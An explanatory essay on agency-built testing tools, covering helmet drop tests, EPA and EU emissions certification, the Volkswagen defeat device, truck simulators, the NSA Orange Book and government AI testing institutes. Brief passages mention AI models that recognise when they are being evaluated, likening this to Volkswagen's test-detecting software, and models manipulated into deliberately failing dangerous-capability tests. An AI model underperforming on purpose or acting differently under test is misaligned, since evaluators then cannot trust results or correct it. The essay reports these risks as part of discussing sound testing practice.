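# Regulators that build their own testing tools: emissions, cybersecurity, bank stress tests and AI

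## What does it mean for a regulator to build its own test?

Government agencies that set safety and performance rules for products usually leave manufacturers, or laboratories the manufacturers pay, to check that the products comply. Some agencies build the test as well. An agency-built test is one whose method and software a public body develops itself, regardless of who runs it. Agencies write the software that calculates a truck's fuel consumption, run the laboratory that measures a car's exhaust, or own the statistical model that projects a bank's losses in a recession. In the 2020s governments began to do the same for artificial intelligence. The UK and Singapore publish free software for testing AI models, and the United States keeps part of its testing classified.

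The trade term for checking products against rules is conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides it into steps. A standard sets requirements, and a test produces information about the product. In a separate step, someone uses that information to decide whether the product meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. Later checks keep the statement valid.

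### Four jobs

The work behind an agency-built test can usefully be divided into four jobs: writing the rule, designing the test, running the test and judging the result. The design job tends to be overlooked because the rule often contains it. But a rule that a helmet must protect the head leaves most of the requirement undefined until somebody decides how far to drop the helmet, what to drop it onto, and which reading counts as a failure.

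Private organizations designed the first bicycle helmet tests in the United States. In 1994 Congress made their standards temporarily binding and told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods, to write a permanent one. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998) borrows heavily from the private standards.

In the central test, a technician fixes the helmet to a metal headform with an accelerometer inside and drops it onto a steel anvil, from about 2 metres if the anvil is flat and 1.2 metres if it is shaped like a dome or a kerb. The helmet fails if the headform's peak acceleration exceeds 300 times that of gravity. CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* calls for at least eight samples of each size and model. Before the drops, two samples spend at least four hours at room temperature, two in the cold, two in the heat and two under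 water.

Who runs the drop test depends on whether the helmet is for an adult or a child. The maker may test an adult helmet itself under what the law calls a "reasonable testing program", which it may define as long as the programme gives reasonable assurance that the helmets comply. CPSC's *Rules Requiring a General Certificate of Conformity* confirms that a firm's own tests are enough for products not meant for children. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *CPSIA testing requirements for bicycle helmets* says that a children's helmet is one aimed at people up to age 12. These helmets must be tested by an outside laboratory that the agency has accepted. CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance* says there are more than 600 such laboratories worldwide.

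In both cases the maker or importer issues the certificate. Carnahan and Phelps would call that a supplier's declaration and reserve "certification" for an independent verdict, but American product law uses "certificate" for either. The agency makes its own judgement later, if at all. It can take samples off the market and test them at its laboratory in Rockville, Maryland. It does all its compliance testing for helmets there, according to the Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *A Visit to the CPSC Lab in 2013*. A bad result can lead to a recall, seizure of the goods or a fine.

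### Who tests, and with whose tools

Self-testing, in which a firm tests its own product against a written standard, is cheap and quick. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration appropriate where a failure would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can remove bad products from the market. CPSC reasoned similarly in 1998. The Snell Memorial Foundation, a private body with its own helmet standard, wanted helmets cleared before sale, as its own scheme required. CPSC refused, saying that firms already complied well with its other rules and that it could inspect firms, recall products and impose fines. It gave no figures to support its claim about compliance.

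In third-party testing, an outside laboratory tests the firm's product. This is attractive because the laboratory doesn't sell the product, but its customer is usually the firm under test. That is one reason for accreditation, in which another body checks that the laboratory is competent and impartial.

An agency can also run the tests itself. The tester is then not paid by the company whose product it tests, but an agency can seldom test every product, so agencies with laboratories tend to test a sample. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does this with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It picks models likely to match or beat the best existing ones and tests some of them before release.

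In the last and least familiar arrangement, the agency builds the software and the firm runs it. The European Union does this for the carbon dioxide emissions of lorries and buses, with a simulation program called VECTO. *CO2 standards for heavy-duty vehicles* (Rodrigues, 2025) describes the process. The manufacturer enters data on the engine, tyres, air drag and other components, most of it from standardised physical tests. The program assigns the vehicle to a class, selects the driving cycles and payloads for that class, and calculates fuel consumption and emissions. It then adds a cryptographic fingerprint to the output file so that any later change to the figures can be detected. The manufacturer needs a licence to run the program for official purposes, and national authorities supervise its use.

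This section uses "build" a little loosely. Graz University of Technology and the consultancy Ricardo-AEA wrote VECTO under contract. The European Commission owns the tool, and its Joint Research Centre maintains it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a counterpart, the *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Model (GEM) for Medium- and Heavy-Duty Vehicle Compliance*, a free desktop program that truck makers could use to show that they met the agency's standards. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed all of the agency's greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, so the program no longer has an official use.

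Firms must run VECTO, but other agency-built software is optional, including Inspect, UK AISI's framework for writing and scoring AI tests. The table shows who does each job in the cases so far.

| Product | Writes the rule | Designs the test | Runs the test | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult bicycle helmet, US | CPSC | CPSC, from private standards | The maker, or a laboratory it chooses | The maker; CPSC may check later |
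| Child's bicycle helmet, US | CPSC | CPSC, from private standards | A laboratory that CPSC accepts | The maker, on the laboratory's results |
| Helmet that CPSC samples from the market | CPSC | CPSC, from private standards | CPSC | CPSC |
| New heavy truck, EU | EU institutions | European Commission | The maker, under licence | National approval authority |
| Frontier AI model at UK AISI | Nobody: the test enforces no rule | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI reports; the developer decides on release |

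### Open tools and open content

A test consists of a tool and its content. The tool is the software or apparatus that runs and scores the test, and the content is whatever goes into it, such as questions, scenarios, driving cycles or drop heights. Whether the tool is public and whether the content is public are separate questions, though people often treat them as one.

Anyone can read VECTO's source code, and a manufacturer can run the program in a development mode, changing the parameters freely to see how a new gearbox would affect the score. Anyone can also download Inspect, but a government that uses it to test whether an AI model could help make a chemical weapon has good reason to keep the questions secret. Publishing them could help an attacker, and it would also let a developer train a model on the answers. For years the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did the reverse in its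 stress tests for large banks. It published the hypothetical recession but withheld the full model used to calculate the banks' losses. Both the tool and the questions can also be secret. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the United States has run a classified benchmarking process for AI since June 2026.

The helmet rule is a halfway position. Every permitted drop is public, but the maker doesn't know which ones the agency will choose. A helmet fails if it fails under any permitted combination of impact point, anvil, order and temperature, and the agency looks for the worst combination.

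### Why an agency would build

A truck maker knows its engines far better than any official does, and an AI developer knows how it trained its model. Economists call this information asymmetry. If the firm also chooses what to measure, the agency sees only what the firm thought worth measuring. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the freedom to choose which risks to test as one source of an outside tester's legitimacy, and adds that a state body can draw on security information that others lack. Building the tool narrows the gap in knowledge but doesn't close it. VECTO still runs on the manufacturer's own component data, so EU law also requires certified component tests, record checks on 2% to 10% of each maker's registered vehicles, and physical tests on the road.

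A written standard also has to be interpreted, and whoever certifies the product has an interest in interpreting it generously. Some of these problems came up while the helmet rule was in draft. The draft barred a firm from certifying a production lot if testing showed that "a bicycle helmet" might not comply. Trek, a bicycle company, asked for "any bicycle helmet", arguing that one anomalous result should not hold up a whole lot. CPSC saw no difference in meaning, refused, and rewrote the clause to make clear that one failure should trigger an investigation of the lot. The draft also required labels likely to stay legible for the life of the helmet. A testing laboratory objected that nobody could test for that and that laboratories would disagree. CPSC knew of no suitable test either, so it settled for "durable". Software leaves less room for differing interpretations, because two manufacturers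 that enter the same numbers into the same version of VECTO get the same answer.

The EU's main reason for building its own test was comparability. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2400* (2017) states in its recitals that without a common method, nobody could compare trucks objectively or design a policy to reward the efficient ones. Trucks are almost custom-made, so physically testing every variant would have cost too much, and the Commission chose simulation instead. It found no suitable software on the market and decided to develop its own.

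AI testing has the same problem, and building national tools has not solved it. Raconteur, a British business publication, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to UK AISI but objected that its methods differed from those of its American counterpart. An agency's own tool makes results comparable among the firms that use it, but a firm tested by several agencies with different tools can get contradictory results.

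### Why an agency might not

Money is the obvious obstacle, and most of the spending goes on upkeep. Since 2017 the EU has had to extend VECTO's legal scope to new kinds of lorry and bus and then to hydrogen vehicles, and manufacturers test a trial version of each update before it becomes official. An agency that stops maintaining its tool ends up certifying new products with a test designed for older ones.

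In some fields, regulators have more trouble finding skilled staff than money. CEPA attributes UK AISI's standing partly to staff it hired from Google DeepMind and other leading AI companies, on terms few regulators could match. Testing may also take longer than a developer with a launch date is willing to wait. UK AISI's automated tests take a few days, but its most thorough ones, in which human experts probe the model, can take several weeks.

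Liability is harder to assign when the regulator builds the test. A firm that sells a dangerous product after passing its own test can blame only itself. But if the agency built the test, the firm can argue that it passed the government's test, and an injured customer may ask why that test was so poor. How well either argument works in court depends on the country and the statute.

Arguably, the deepest difficulty is that an agency that builds its own test has a reason to defend it. Suppose trucks burn more fuel on the road than the official program predicts. An agency that adopted someone else's method can drop it, but one that wrote the program has to admit that it made a mistake and that every certificate based on the program is suspect. Public source code and road tests help because they let outsiders find the error first. UK AISI avoids the problem by not certifying systems at all, because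 it thinks the science is too young to support a confident statement that a given system is safe.

### Capture and gaming

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials depend on industry for data and expertise, may hope to work there one day, and hear from companies far more often than from the people their rules protect. A single decision rarely proves capture. For example, helmet makers including Trek and Bell Sports told the Consumer Product Safety Commission that testing every combination of visor and face shield would use up too many helmets, and the agency agreed to test attachments only where they could affect the result. This was a concession to industry, but a sensible one, since a visor that doesn't affect the strength of a chin strap need not be attached when the strap is tested.

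Gaming means improving a test result without improving the thing the test is meant to measure. The general principle, known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, testers are allowed to strike a helmet only on or above a marked line, so a maker who cared only about the certificate could put all the good foam above the line and skimp below it. The best-known cases involve cars, where manufacturers fitted defeat devices, which are software or hardware that makes a vehicle run cleaner under test conditions than on the road. In tests for dangerous AI abilities, the incentive is instead to score low, because a low score is the reassuring result. UK AISI has raised the possibility that somebody could manipulate a system into failing such a test on purpose, and it works to draw out the most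 a model can do.

### Regulators and testing institutes

Several bodies that build tests for AI are testing institutes, not regulators. When a result is bad, they can report it, but only a regulator can respond with an order, a ban or a fine.

CPSC and the EPA are regulators, and no one may sell a new car in the United States without the EPA's certificate. The Federal Reserve supervises banks and uses its stress tests to help set how much capital large banks must hold. For European trucks, the Commission maintains the tool and can correct a manufacturer's reported emissions, while national authorities approve the vehicles. NIST writes standards and test methods but does not regulate industry; its work becomes binding when a law or another agency requires it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority regulates telecommunications and media, but its AI testing software is voluntary.

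The American AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives the full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The federal framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

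UK AISI has no power over companies either. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, noted that the institute is not a regulator and that developers decide whether to release a model. Its findings can still lead a company to change a product. By CEPA's account, it found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before the model's release in 2025.

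## Did government laboratories and software stop carmakers from cheating emissions tests?

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tested cars on its own driving cycle since 1972, and it brought its first cases against carmakers for defeating the test in 1973. It caught some offenders with its own equipment but missed the most notorious, Volkswagen, from the 2009 models until 2014, when a university team published on-road emissions measurements for two of the cars. With the software that regulators later wrote for trucks, manufacturers could cheat through the data they entered rather than during a test run.

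### How a car gets its certificate

A carmaker applies for a certificate for each test group, a set of models that share engine and emission-control features. It tests the cars itself and sends in the results. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, describes the test. A driver runs the car through a prescribed sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers connected to an electric motor that imitates the resistance of a road. Equipment collects the exhaust in bags for analysis during the drive.

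The basic cycle imitates city driving and lasts 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. It was the only cycle in 1972. The EPA has since added tests of highway driving, hard acceleration at high speed, air conditioning on a 95°F (35°C) day, and the city cycle at 20°F (−7°C).

Using a fixed test cycle makes sense because, if every car follows the same speeds at the same temperature, differences in the results probably come from the cars. But federal regulations publish the speeds, so an engineer designing a car knows what speed the test requires at every second.

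The EPA checks some of the results at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It has typically retested about 15% of test groups, choosing two-thirds at random and targeting the rest, according to TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*. The federal rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Confirmatory certification testing* (2026), lets the agency have the test cars delivered wherever it chooses, or test them at the maker's facility with equipment the agency specifies. Makers must also borrow some cars back from their owners and test them at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles. The EPA tests used cars too, but only a few dozen a year, according to Yacobucci's briefing for Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015).

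A retest at Ann Arbor could show whether a maker had reported its results honestly, but not how the car behaved in conditions outside the test cycle. For that, the EPA relied on the maker's description of its own design. Makers must disclose every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses something such as temperature, speed or gear and adjusts the emission controls in response. Many of these are legitimate, since a car may need to weaken a control temporarily to avoid engine damage. The law also makes exceptions for devices that work only while the engine starts, for emergency vehicles, and for conditions that the standard cycles already cover. Any other device that weakens the controls in normal driving is an illegal defeat device.

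So the government laboratory repeated the maker's test, and the maker told the government what happened the rest of the time.

### The truck engines of 1998

Several early cases involved conditions that the test cycle omitted. General Motors sold about 470,000 Cadillacs from the 1991 to 1995 model years with undisclosed fuelling software. Their carbon monoxide emissions rose when the climate control was on, but the city test cycle did not capture this increase because it runs with the air conditioning off.

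The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) describes a settlement with seven manufacturers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, which together had 95% of US heavy diesel engine sales. The government alleged that they had sold 1.3 million engines that met the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog and soot, during the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the limit on the highway. It estimated the excess at 1.3 million tons in 1998 alone, or 6% of all NOx from cars, trucks and industry that year.

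Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* explained that the test imitated stop-and-go city driving, while the engines had a fuel-saving mode for highway speeds. Tuning a diesel engine for economy tends to raise NOx, so the manufacturer could offer better mileage without the test measuring the extra pollution. Software like this doesn't need to recognise a test if its designer knows that the test includes no long stretch of steady driving.

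The manufacturers denied polluting illegally and said the EPA had known what they were doing, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*. They settled, so no court decided between the two accounts. If the manufacturers were right, the EPA had tolerated a flaw in its own test for years, which would also reflect badly on the test. The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, rebuilds, recalls and new testing, plus $109.5 million on other projects.

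This case still supports having a government laboratory. The EPA discovered the problem in 1997 by testing one of the engines itself. The engines passed the standard test, so the agency presumably tested this one differently. The settlement also required tests beyond the standard one, to show that the companies had not fitted new defeat devices.

As part of the settlement, a team at West Virginia University also pioneered portable emissions testing, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA*. One member, the engineer Daniel Carder, later led the research team that exposed Volkswagen.

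### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already found diesel cars in Europe emitting an average of four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know whether diesels built for stricter American limits did better. It hired the West Virginia team, which had proposed options costing up to about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

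In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars, two rented and one borrowed from a private owner. They checked each for fault codes and found none. They put a portable analyser in each car to sample the exhaust continuously, and drove five fixed routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, covering motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle.

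Their report calls the cars A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst performers as Volkswagens, and Yacobucci identified the third car as a BMW.

| Car | How it controls NOx | NOx on the five road routes | NOx on the city cycle in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Volkswagen, 2.0 litres | A trap that stores NOx and is periodically cleared | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
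| B, Volkswagen, 2.0 litres | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C, BMW, 3.0 litres | Urea injected into the exhaust | At or below the limit, except about 10 times over it on mountain roads | Not tested |

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, lent the team its certification laboratory at El Monte, and both Volkswagens passed there, which makes their road results damning. The cars even had an advantage on the road, because their engines were already warm and a diesel normally emits most of its NOx when started cold. Faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation, because the team had compared its portable analyser with the laboratory's equipment. The BMW's results made it hard to argue that a diesel could not meet the limit.

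Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars, too few to represent the market, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. On the drive to Seattle, car B averaged six times the emissions limit but met it on flat stretches under cruise control. That pattern could have had several innocent causes, and CARB and the EPA took more than a year to rule them out.

### Fifteen months of questions

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The company's 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice describes what followed. CARB, working with the EPA, ran more tests of its own and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the cause, so the company offered technical explanations and a series of "fixes". It admitted the defeat device to the two agencies on 3 September 2015, according to CARB (2015), and the EPA made its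 accusation public on 18 September.

The device recognised when the car was being tested, which the truck engines of 1998 had not needed to do. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers concluded that they could not build a diesel that both met the new American NOx limits and sold well. They knew that regulators would use published driving cycles, so they wrote software that compared the car's motion with those cycles. When the pattern matched, the car ran in a clean mode. Otherwise it cut back its emission controls. Some engineers objected that autumn, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

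Part failures in customers' cars nearly exposed Volkswagen's scheme around 2012. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and added a second way to detect a test, by checking whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new software in older cars during routine maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement. AI testers now have a similar problem with models that can recognise an evaluation.

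Larger 3.0-litre engines from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had a defeat device that made them inject less urea on the road than in the test. Using less urea let Audi fit a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and reduced the need for refills. CARB found evidence of the device with new screening tests on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, and confronted the company on 2 November 2015.

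### Why Ann Arbor missed it

The EPA gave its auditors three reasons for missing Volkswagen's cheating. Diesels were a tiny share of American cars and did not seem to merit special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, although the law required it to. And the agency used only the standard test cycles when it retested cars, so it could not detect software designed to lower emissions specifically on those cycles.

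These are the agency's own explanations, and the EPA Office of Inspector General did not examine how the programme had worked before 2015. The first reason fairly describes how any laboratory with limited capacity sets priorities. The second is a weak defence, because a system that relies on cheats to confess is not designed to find them. The third may look obvious only in hindsight, but the agency had encountered defeat devices in almost every decade of the programme.

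Regulators had also applied the lesson of 1998 only to heavy-duty engines. By the time of the West Virginia study, makers of these engines had to meet emissions requirements in real use on the road, but no such requirement applied to cars, as Thompson and colleagues pointed out.

Other warnings went unused. Analysts later found that roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the study. The EPA used such data only occasionally because there was so much of it and its quality was uneven. Neither the carmakers' tests of used cars nor the EPA's showed anything wrong, because both followed the standard procedures. More government testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. Yacobucci observed that the European system relied more heavily on government testing before sale and did not catch Volkswagen either.

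### Tests that carmakers can't rehearse

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car on any cycle that resembled normal driving. CARB also announced enhanced tests for diesel cars. The EPA calls its version "special testing". Its engineers may alter a standard cycle, invent a new one, or fit portable instruments and take the car on the road. They look for a change in the car's behaviour that the maker has not disclosed.

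Keeping the test method secret matters because engineers can't program a car to recognise an unpublished test cycle. Secrecy also makes testing less predictable for honest firms. The auditors suggested that the EPA explain the general scope of the tests to manufacturers but keep the specific methods secret.

Special testing soon led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler, in January 2017, of fitting an illegal device to diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram pickups from the 2014 to 2016 model years. The auditors concluded that the agency now had reasonable assurance of detecting fraud, and outside experts told them that special testing was the key safeguard. That is encouraging, though an agency can't tell from the cheats it has caught how many it has missed.

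The auditors were less satisfied with how firmly the practice was established. In 2018 the EPA had no written procedure for it, and the auditors worried that a tight budget might end it. The number of staff checking cars had stayed flat since 2012, while the numbers of applications and cars on the road had grown. The agency agreed to write the procedure by mid-2019.

Special testing also does little about legal gaming, which requires no hidden software. The auditors noted that the gap between test results and real driving tends to widen over time as carmakers tune their cars to the standard test cycles.

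Even the dynamometer depends on a number supplied by the carmaker. This number, the road load, determines how hard the rollers should resist, and it depends on the car's tyres, drivetrain and air drag. If a carmaker understates it, the rollers resist too little and the car appears cleaner and more economical than it is. EPA audits of road loads led to a $100 million penalty. For trucks, regulators came to rely on such numbers for almost the whole test.

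### Software in place of the truck

A carmaker can certify many near-identical cars with one test, but trucks vary too much for that. A manufacturer that offers five engines, four gearboxes, six axle ratios, ten kinds of tyre and five cabs can build 6,000 different trucks from 30 components. Testing every truck would not be feasible, so both the EPA and the European Commission chose to test the components and calculate each truck's emissions from the results.

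The EPA's program was GEM and the Commission's is VECTO, the Vehicle Energy Consumption Calculation Tool. Both deal with carbon dioxide and fuel, not NOx, and both rest on the same school physics. At each moment of a simulated journey the truck needs a certain force at its wheels:

F = ma + mg sin θ + C<sub>r</sub>mg cos θ + ½ρC<sub>d</sub>Av²

The first term is the force needed to accelerate a truck of mass m, and the second is the force needed to climb a slope of angle θ. The third is the tyres' rolling resistance, with coefficient C<sub>r</sub>. The last is air drag, which depends on air density (ρ), the truck's shape and frontal area (C<sub>d</sub>A) and the square of its speed. The program converts the total force into a demand on the engine, allowing for losses in the axles and gearbox and for accessories such as the fan. It then looks up the fuel use in a map of the engine's consumption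 at each speed and torque, and adds it up over the journey.

VECTO uses an engine map measured on a test bench and a drag figure measured by driving a truck at constant speed on a track. Manufacturers can use standard values for certain components instead of measuring them, but these values are deliberately unfavourable. The simulated journeys include long-haul motorway driving and regional deliveries, each with a light and a heavier load. VECTO then calculates fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre and per tonne carried.

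GEM's first version, for trucks from model year 2014, assumed a standard engine and used data on only a few features, such as tyres and aerodynamics. From model year 2021, manufacturers also entered their own engine maps and transmission data. The program simulated each truck over a stop-and-go cycle and at steady speeds of 55 and 65 miles per hour, and reported grams of carbon dioxide per ton-mile.

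A simulated truck can't detect a test and behave differently, but its manufacturer may be tempted to misstate the inputs. For a 40-tonne truck cruising on a flat road at 85 km/h, with a drag area of 5.5 square metres and a rolling coefficient of 0.0055, rolling resistance is about 2,160 newtons and air drag about 1,840. Understating the drag area by 10% would cut the calculated force by nearly 5%, which would lower the official fuel figure.

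European law therefore requires a road check of finished trucks. Technicians measure the fuel a truck burns and the torque at its driven wheels. VECTO then calculates how much fuel the engine and drivetrain should have needed to produce that torque, and the truck fails if it burned over 7.5% more. This works well for catching a false engine map or gearbox figure, but it can't catch the drag error in the example above, because extra drag raises the torque measured at the wheels and therefore the fuel VECTO calculates. Regulators have to repeat the drag test to catch that error. As a similar safeguard for GEM, the EPA could order audits of the measurements behind a manufacturer's inputs.

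### CO2MPAS and the incentive to look dirty

The Commission also wrote a simulator for cars, for temporary use. In 2017 the EU began replacing its old laboratory cycle, the NEDC, with a more realistic one, the WLTP, which generally gives higher carbon dioxide figures. But the legal targets up to 2020 used the old cycle. The Joint Research Centre built CO2MPAS to convert WLTP results into NEDC figures, so that carmakers would not have to test every car twice.

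The manufacturer ran the new test, entered the results and the car's technical data into the program, and declared a figure for the old cycle. If the program's estimate was no more than 4% above the declared figure, that figure stood. If the gap was larger, the car needed a physical test on the old cycle.

As a further check, the system attached a random number to each result and used it to select roughly one in ten for a physical test, even when the figures agreed. The manufacturer had to submit its data before it found out which cars would be tested. Random selection is cheaper than testing every car and harder to plan around than a fixed inspection schedule.

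The lottery guarded against figures that were too low on the old test. But in July 2018 the Commission reported that manufacturers were declaring carbon dioxide values on the new test that averaged 4.5% above what they had measured, and in some cases 13% above.

Carmakers had an incentive to exaggerate their own pollution because the EU planned to define its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 level on the new test. A company that started from an inflated 2021 figure could meet part of its later target by declaring honestly. The Commission also saw signs that some makers had tested cars with the stop-start system switched off or the battery run down, either of which raises fuel use.

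Carmakers could inflate their values without a defeat device or an error in the simulator, because the rules let them declare a value higher than the one measured, on the assumption that no carmaker would want to. The Commission could see the inflation because it had both the measured and the declared values. The EU then tightened the test conditions and based the later targets on measured values.

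### What happened to the tools after the 2026 repeal

CO2MPAS was no longer needed for its main purpose after the EU moved its targets to the new test cycle in 2021, as planned. GEM ended more abruptly, when the EPA repealed its vehicle greenhouse gas standards. The EPA finalised the repeal on 12 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 April, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026). The repeal covered all three phases of the truck standards, according to the National Law Review.

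Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* notes that the repeal removed the federal duties to measure, report and certify greenhouse gas emissions, as well as the limits. More than a decade of work on GEM did not prevent the repeal of the rule it supported.

The Ann Arbor laboratory, by contrast, never depended on a single rule. The repeal covers greenhouse gases but leaves in place the limits on NOx, carbon monoxide and other pollutants, which the laboratory was checking long before 2009. Separate fuel economy laws also require tests and labels for new cars. The EPA says the laboratory serves its programmes for cars, heavy-duty engines and off-road engines.

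California and other states, along with environmental groups, have announced court challenges. If they win, the EPA may need GEM again, and it would have to update the program for any trucks manufacturers had designed in the meantime.

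## Why did US agencies hand security testing to private laboratories but keep the test tools?

The EPA still runs its own car laboratory after half a century. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects classified government systems, began evaluating commercial computer products in the 1980s but had stopped by 2000. Its evaluations were slow, few buyers wanted the products it rated most highly, and European laboratories were doing similar work for less. Cryptography testing is split between private laboratories, which examine the products, and NIST, which keeps the software that sets and marks the basic tests. This works because most cryptographic calculations have a definite right answer, which a computer can check without human judgement.

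### The Orange Book

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the NSA's scheme to around 1970, when the American military wanted people with different security clearances to share a mainframe without reading each other's secrets. The Defense Department first paid contractors to develop secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided to write criteria that commercial manufacturers could meet with their own products. It set up an evaluation centre inside the NSA in 1981, after considering NIST as the location, and published the criteria in 1983 as the "Orange Book".

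The book defined a ladder of ratings. The counts below come from Lipner's table of evaluations and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Rating | What it required, roughly | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files, if only by group | 1 |
| C2 | The same for each individual user, plus a log of activity and the clearing of reused storage | 32 |
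| B1 | Security labels such as "Secret", enforced whatever the user wants | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy, a structured design and attempts to break in | 6 |
| B3 | A minimal, tamper-resistant security core | 5 |
| A1 | Formal methods to show that the design matches the policy | 4 |

There were 76 evaluations in 15 years. The centre's leaders had expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings, and they thought the interesting work would be at B2 and above. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher.

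In the evaluations Chokhani (1992) describes, two or three evaluators first visited the manufacturer to judge whether the design could plausibly earn the rating. A team of three to five then followed the product's development and explained how the criteria applied to it. Once the design was frozen, five to eight people studied the documentation and wrote a report of 100 to 200 pages, which a board of senior experts reviewed. Finally, the team ran the manufacturer's tests and a smaller number of its own. The rating covered one release of the software on one set of hardware, so even a minor revision needed another evaluation until the centre introduced a lighter procedure for the lower ratings.

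The whole process could take two or three years, according to *System Evaluation and Assurance* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Products on the approved list were usually one or two generations behind the market. Chokhani counted 16 products on the list and 30 more in evaluation. Smith found in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* that the centre finished about three evaluations a year in the 1980s and typically about five in the 1990s. Smith thought limited staff would explain the low rate.

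The NSA owned the criteria but still faced arguments about what they meant. The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people evaluated the products. Evaluators and manufacturers posted more than 2,500 messages on an online forum about questions such as whether the access rules applied to messages passing between two programs. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the book required very little at those levels. Manufacturers hired contractors to write documents that their own engineers didn't use.

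Some of the strictness was justified. An early draft of the criteria named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 RACF got only a C1, reportedly because it didn't keep data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the computer too much, but a competing product included it and earned a C2.

Weak demand did as much damage as slow evaluation. A larger staff would have shortened the queue, but it would not have created customers for B3 systems. Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major manufacturer in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. A 1987 policy, promoted as "C2 by '92", told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and completed evaluations rose to a peak of 17 in 1994. But manufacturers complained that agencies kept getting waivers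 to buy unevaluated products (Epstein, 1996, *NIST/NSA Formally Unveils Trust Technology Assessment Program*).

### How the laboratories took over

The NSA's centre refused to evaluate foreign manufacturers' products. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), this encouraged other countries to write their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK agreed on a common set, ITSEC, and used commercial laboratories to apply it. American companies that sold in Europe then faced two evaluations.

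Many vendors preferred European evaluations under ITSEC, which let a company define the security features its product was meant to have, while the US Orange Book prescribed them. European evaluations were also cheaper. Smith cites one vendor's informal estimate of $2.5 million for an Orange Book evaluation at level B1 and about $1 million for a roughly comparable European one. By his count, the United States carried out less than a quarter of the evaluations completed from 1996 to 1999.

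NIST and the NSA had already begun planning to license American laboratories. Under the plan Epstein described, laboratories would evaluate C2 products and the NSA's expert board would review their work. The agencies paid Computer Sciences Corporation to try this on a Hewlett-Packard operating system. The company spent about six person-years on it just to get through the review of its preliminary report. Private evaluators were slow too, so the NSA's civil servants were not solely to blame for the earlier delays.

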